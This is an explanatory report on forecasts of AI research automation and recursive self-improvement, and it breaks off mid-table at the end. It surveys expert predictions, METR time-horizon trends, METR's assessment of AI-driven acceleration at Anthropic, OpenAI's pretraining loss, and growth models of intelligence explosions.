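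In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, his 2025 example of a job that requires learning over time. He has brought his forecast date forward even though he thinks this obstacle remains. He now expects narrow skill at AI research to come first, and AI researchers to build the more general abilities afterwards.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, has one of the shortest timelines. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that AI would become much better than humans at almost everything (superintelligence) within a year if developers did not slow down.

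According to Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy's much-quoted "decade" referred to agents that someone could hire like an employee or an intern. It was not a forecast for self-modifying AI.

Some people who follow the field closely are sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

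| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), July 2025 | Continual learning | No date, but "not as difficult as it seems" |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee, including continual learning | About a decade |
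| Sholto Douglas (Anthropic), December 2025 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | During 2026 |
| Jack Clark (Anthropic), May 2026 | A leading model trains its own successor | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly months |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
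| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | About one in three within a year |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that leads to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The later forecasts look much sooner than the earlier ones, but they also concern different events. In 2025 these forecasters were mostly predicting when AI would learn on the job, and in 2026 they were predicting when it would do research or surpass every expert. Patel is the clearest case of a forecaster choosing an earlier date for the same event. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away.

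### Why the answers differ so much

Small changes in a question's wording can change a forecast a lot. One respondent to the continual learning survey gave a 40% chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years, but would have said about 65% if the question had been about working prototypes that were not yet widely used because of cost, reliability or security.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists several events that people mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the arrival of a system with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Years could separate the first of these from the last.

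Even Douglas's forecast for 2026 is hard to grade, because "continual learning" can mean different things. The forecast looks set to fail if the term means that a general-purpose assistant updates its weights as it works. If good notes and skill files also count, as Mowshowitz expected they would, someone could argue that it came true.

Readers can also mistake an expected share for a probability. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. This does not mean the scenario had a 23% chance of happening, just as a party that expects 23% of the vote does not have a 23% chance of winning the election. The institute's report at first presented the figure as the scenario's probability, but the institute later corrected the wording.

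Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI research automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field gives three explanations: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join these companies, they see its progress up close once there, and their employers gain from exaggerating it. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot".

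Nathan Lambert argues in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the competitive culture of AI companies and San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. This is a good reason not to treat the predictions of Amodei, Douglas and Clark, who all work at Anthropic, as independent. But insiders see models months before anyone else, so ignoring their predictions would discard some of the best evidence.

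Surveys also go out of date quickly. Field published his follow-up about a year after the interviews. If time horizons double every four months, the best models could by then handle tasks eight times as long as they could at the time of the interviews. Patel changed his mind in about three months, so if he had answered a survey in spring that was published in autumn, it would have reported a view he no longer held.

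### How accurate past forecasts were

The panel's median expert expected AI to score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked. Still, the forecast was about five years too slow, and the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

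The spring 2026 survey had a similar result. The institute asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

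This makes the experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks look too late. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or roughly half a year if the 80% horizon also doubles about every four months. Progress would have to slow sharply for it to take until 2030.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, included his own forecasts, some of which he calls rushed. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

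In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median date was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, making this the largest error Todd found. The survey is part of a series that began in 2016, and the older dates in that series are now mainly useful as a record of what researchers once expected.

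Some forecasts have been accurate or too fast. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its quantitative measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed two years away would take two years and eight months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

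The most widely publicised forecasts have a worse record. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous scoreboard, counts one success among the five it has settled. The failures include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Because the scoreboard selects forecasts for their publicity, it can't show how accurate company leaders are in general. Amodei's error was mostly in timing, at least at his own company, where Claude was writing close to 90% of the code by May 2026. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that something a company leader promises in six months can be expected in six to 18 months.

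Given the panel's record, its dates for test scores probably need to move earlier, but there is much less reason to move its dates for changes in the wider economy. A model training its own successor is more like a test score than an economic change, because a company can measure whether the successor is better without waiting for the rest of the world to adopt it. The shorter dates for AI research automation are therefore more believable than the panel's record on employment would suggest. The case for shorter dates is weaker for continual learning in products, which also depends on cost and customers' willingness to use it.

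The panel has changed its long-term view only slightly. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. When it asked them again about nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Either the panelists learned too little from their forecasting errors, or they think benchmark results are a poor guide to AI's effect on society.

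AI systems may soon be able to answer such questions themselves. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unknown how well they do on less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first.

Todd traces his early errors to two mistakes. First, he assumed that a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress on a logarithmic scale would double it again, to 20%. Second, he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend.

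## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters who distrust expert opinion can measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend. The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons, which track the length of tasks a model can complete. In November 2026, METR also published a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text. All three point to faster progress than in earlier years, but none measures self-modification directly.

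### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, developed the measure at METR. They gave people with relevant expertise a set of mostly software tasks and timed them. A task's length is the average time of the people who completed it. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

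P = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, T is the length of the task in human time, and b sets how steeply success falls off. When T equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The hours are always human hours, and the model itself may finish much faster.

The curve is quite shallow. Anthropic reports that METR put the 50% horizon of its Mythos Preview model at 16 hours or more, and METR's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.85, and the model would complete 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour ones.

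*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these figures in November with harder tasks. The best public models now reach 27 hours at 50% success, and this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the newest models' curves are as shallow as Mythos Preview's, their horizon at 80% success is about five hours.

### From a trend to a date

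If the doubling continues, the horizon after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d),

where h₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times today's 27. Getting there takes 2.63 doublings, which at 3.6 months each is 9.5 months. The table also shows the result for the older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
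|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 44 months (mid-2030) |

None of these dates is a forecast of self-modification. A model that can complete a year-long programming task could still have fixed weights, and people could still train its successor. Building a leading model takes a large team, a lot of computing power and repeated decisions about what to try next, while a time horizon describes a single, already specified task that one person could do. Success half the time is also a low standard when a failed training run is very expensive. But AI could build its successor well before it reaches a one-year horizon, because a company can split a research project into thousands of short tasks and give them to many agents at once.

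The doubling time matters more than the exact starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would move every date in the table by a little over four months. Using the slower trend delays the one-month horizon by about nine months and the one-year horizon by almost two years.

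A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

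By Anthropic's figures, its best models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, but progress may not have slowed at all, because almost three of the first year's doublings fell in the easy stretch. That stretch can't explain the fast growth of 2026, since leading models were past it by then.

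### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's ability to complete longer tasks is only indirect evidence that it is speeding up AI research. More direct evidence has to come from inside a company, and the most thorough attempt to gather it so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned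 check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

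When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

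METR is much less certain how much of the current acceleration is due to AI, but guessed perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so today's pace is about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to bring forward their forecasts of fully automated research.

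METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR about "signs of life".

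A good rival explanation is that Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had a year earlier. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup.

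A one-off gain should make the trend line steeper but leave it straight, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make it curve upward. One year of data can't distinguish the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived. He thinks Anthropic's internal models, which METR included, rule this out. They are evidence of faster progress, but a steeper straight line would also fit nostalgebraist's explanation.

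METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative on this question. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. At least some public data supports the doubled pace, but readers have to take the 80% on trust.

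Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, relied on the public version of the assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already reached this point. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

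### Why the speed-ups that companies report are so large

Companies' own figures for the effect of AI are often much higher than METR's. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Part of the reason is that engineers do more than write code. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and becomes eight times as fast, but nothing else changes, the engineer finishes the week's work only about 1.8 times as fast.

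Claude's best results come from experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up some training code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It rated Claude's choice above the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026, each with a margin of error of eight or nine points. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen poorly,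 this is not a fair comparison of people and AI, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it may show whether Claude is improving.

In another experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

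Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps are even less reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, some answers in informal polls were as high as 12 times, according to EconoTimes, but METR gave them little weight because people had hardly thought about them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

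Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold speed-up would mean AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely. An employee who finishes four times as many small tools and overdue repairs may honestly report a fourfold gain in the survey, even if the next model arrives only a little sooner.

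### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another measure avoids both surveys and benchmark tasks. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of

−ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls the measure log-perplexity and argues that all developers should use it to track progress.

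OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as above, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47% across these three models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

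In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, suggest that progress should slow down.

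This could be the first sign of AI improving its own pre-training, but there is a simpler explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem, so the figures reflected all at once two years of human research and computing power that OpenAI had not been able to use well. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model released around that time as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the steep decline will flatten once OpenAI has caught up. This is the better default explanation until the decline has lasted longer, because it fits the timing and does not require AI to have suddenly become good at research in February.

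A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's models have shown no matching jump on two broad indexes of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. If so, a model could be much better at predicting one token without improving as much on long tasks.

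### Tasks that a computer can check

Time horizons and capability indexes both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and AI improves fastest on them. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on another coding test that gives models no external tools, although that test had little early data.

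METR's November update included some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result matters more here, because designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so poor judgement may be a shrinking weakness, but there is no doubling time for that improvement yet.

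Horizons measured on real research tasks are also shorter. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of less than three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of this gap is probably real, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and may need less time for a task than METR's testers would.

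Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a larger gap. He finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison uses horizons that other people estimated from capability scores, so some of the difference may come from those estimates. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam says the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

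### Running out of hard tasks

METR also has trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) noted in February that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. That month, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the current pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long they would take a person.

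In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, so either she was about right or the new tasks changed the scale.

The change of tasks also affects the doubling time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of late 2025. Going from that to 27 hours in a year takes two and a half doublings, or one about every five months. METR's 3.6 months is the better estimate, because horizons measured on different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but a five-month doubling time would put the one-month horizon about 13 months away instead of 9.5.

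Harder tasks will not help for long, because timing people on a year-long task takes a year, and at the current pace the horizon would grow tenfold in that time. The one-year horizon in the table may therefore never be measured properly. METR would have to rely on guesses at how long people would take, or on other kinds of evidence, such as what happens inside AI companies.

### No trend yet for continual learning

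These measurements are even less useful for predicting when models will keep learning during use. METR's tests score each task separately, so forgetting everything between tasks doesn't lower a model's score. A model with fixed weights could reach a one-year time horizon if its notes were good enough. Pretraining loss is measured before a model is used, so it can't show whether the model learns during use.

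The research prototypes SEAL, Titans and Hope don't form a trend either, because they differed in size and in what they had to learn. Measuring a trend requires giving successive generations of systems the same test, and forecasters have no such series of results to extend.

A test of continual learning would not be hard to design. A tester could give an accounting assistant that updates its weights a year of bills and corrections, and check every month how well it handles both its newest and its earliest clients. A second assistant with fixed weights and a notes file would do the same work. If the first assistant did better without getting worse at older tasks such as payroll, and its lead grew with each new model, forecasters would have a trend to extrapolate. Until someone collects such data, a predicted date for continual learning is a judgement about when researchers will solve catastrophic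 forgetting and when companies will find continual learning worth selling.

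## Models of AI speeding up its own development

A trend line leaves out the possibility that better AI will speed up the research that produces the next AI. Researchers use growth models borrowed from economics to try to estimate how much difference this would make. The simplest model is a one-line equation, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is about the values of two numbers in it.

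### The feedback loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If effort stays constant, β makes each improvement slower than the last.

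Now suppose AI does the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains the key step: the amount of AI labour is the computing power C multiplied by the software's efficiency A. A company that doubles the efficiency of its AI researchers can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Putting C·A in place of E gives

growth rate of A = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

If C is fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β−λ). With β = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ = 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if λ = 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take just under three years with λ = 1.2 and ten years with λ = 0.8. The eleventh doubling then takes six weeks with λ = 1.2 and two years with λ = 0.8.

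Only the difference between the exponents matters for this ratio. A λ of 1.2 is hard to believe, because it would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles progress, but a λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.6 gives the same accelerating result.

In the accelerating case, the formula reaches infinity after 46 months. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives one reason why it can't. AI improves in rounds, because a company has to design and train a model before that model can help with the next one. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Training a leading model takes weeks, so the rounds will stop shrinking at some point.

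This rules out infinite improvement but still allows an explosion. Suppose every round takes three months, and AI improves twofold in the first, fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. After a year it is more than 30,000 times better. The formula may also understate what could happen, because A measures only efficiency, so raising A adds AI researchers without making any of them smarter.

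### What limited computing power does to the loop

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for running themselves. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may end up waiting for the same few test runs. Modellers therefore often split research effort into labour and computing power:

research output = labour^α × computing power^ζ.

With fixed chips, only labour grows as the software improves, so α replaces λ in the loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, gives rough ranges for these exponents. At the midpoints, α is about 0.21 and β is 0.65, so on fixed chips each doubling takes about 36% longer than the last, even if AI does all the research.

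But the number of chips is growing. At the same midpoints, the doubling time of software quality would stay constant if computing power grew 40% with each doubling. If software quality grows fivefold a year, as METR assumes for the start of 2026, computing power has to grow about 2.2-fold a year to keep the doubling time constant, and METR assumes it will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. So even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress could still be very fast for as long as companies keep buying chips at this rate.

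The other way to get around the shortage is to choose better experiments. A company that learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many. The most detailed public model of an intelligence explosion is built around this idea.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes in METR's time horizons and projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff. It combines training computation and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, and works through three stages:

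1. Coding. The model extends the time horizon trend until AI reaches the horizon that the forecasters think an Automated Coder needs. An Automated Coder is AI for which a leading company would give up its human programmers rather than stop using AI for programming. The trend bends down if computing power or staff grow more slowly, and up as AI helps with the research.
2. Research taste, which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
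3. Self-improvement without people. AI first matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It then becomes superintelligent, which the project defines as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

The website runs many simulations with different parameter values and reports the spread of dates. Some values come from data, but the rest are intuitive guesses, according to the project.

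The predicted date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters think it is, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. When Daniel Kokotajlo assumed steady doubling and kept his other guesses, his date moved five years later, to 2034. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It is also unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Kokotajlo has asked whether one month is enough or whether it must be 100 years.

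After that, the speed depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, taste doesn't improve fast enough on its own, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. Growth in computing power also speeds up progress, so some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher, while in others the acceleration fades until more chips arrive.

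### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa wrote METR's note partly because he found the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. His version has eight parameters instead of 33, and he built it in about 15 hours. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest. If the automated tasks take almost no time, the same amount of human labour completes 1/(1−f) times as much research, which is twice as much at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%.

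The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. METR puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold for f to reach 99%. Software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and f reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. This rough calculation leaves out AI's help with research, which brings the date forward, and two effects that push it back: new ideas get harder to find, and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The full model includes these effects, and its median is 2032.

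Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay the date. In his model, AI never automates the last of the work, time horizons aren't used, and research taste isn't a separate skill that could become superhuman. Even so, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations. The date falls after 2036 only if returns diminish sharply and automation is very slow. He puts little weight on the exact year, but his result is useful because it doesn't depend on the most speculative parts of the larger model.

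### From 2032 to 2027 in eleven months

The AI Futures Project first moved its dates later. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind its scenario *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from correcting two errors in the old model. A bug exaggerated how much AI would help along the way, and the model assumed, without its makers noticing, that software never gets harder to improve. The project said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence.

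New evidence then moved the dates back again. These are the median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change reflects his judgement rather than the trend, and it brings the forecast forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

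In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

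Today's uplift is uncertain. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4. If the doubling time is held fixed, starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The disagreement about today's uplift therefore shifts the forecast by only about two and a half years.

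All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same three people chose the parameters for each method. Their ranges were also wide, with Lifland's middle 80% running from June 2027 to October 2070.

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, everyone who wrote the project's new forecast expected, by 10 November, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's estimate had moved by more than two years in under three months, since he had previously expected even the earlier milestone only in 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

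### Conditioning on a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They kept only the simulations that matched this figure for November 2026. In these simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

Very few simulations passed this filter. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the fastest of the three, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by then had a chance of less than 4%. Such an unlikely measurement may mean that the fast simulations were right, that the model is wrong in a way that also affects its later dates, or that the measurement itself is too high. Filtering accounts for only the first possibility. The forecasters also looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

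They also compared the filtered model with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
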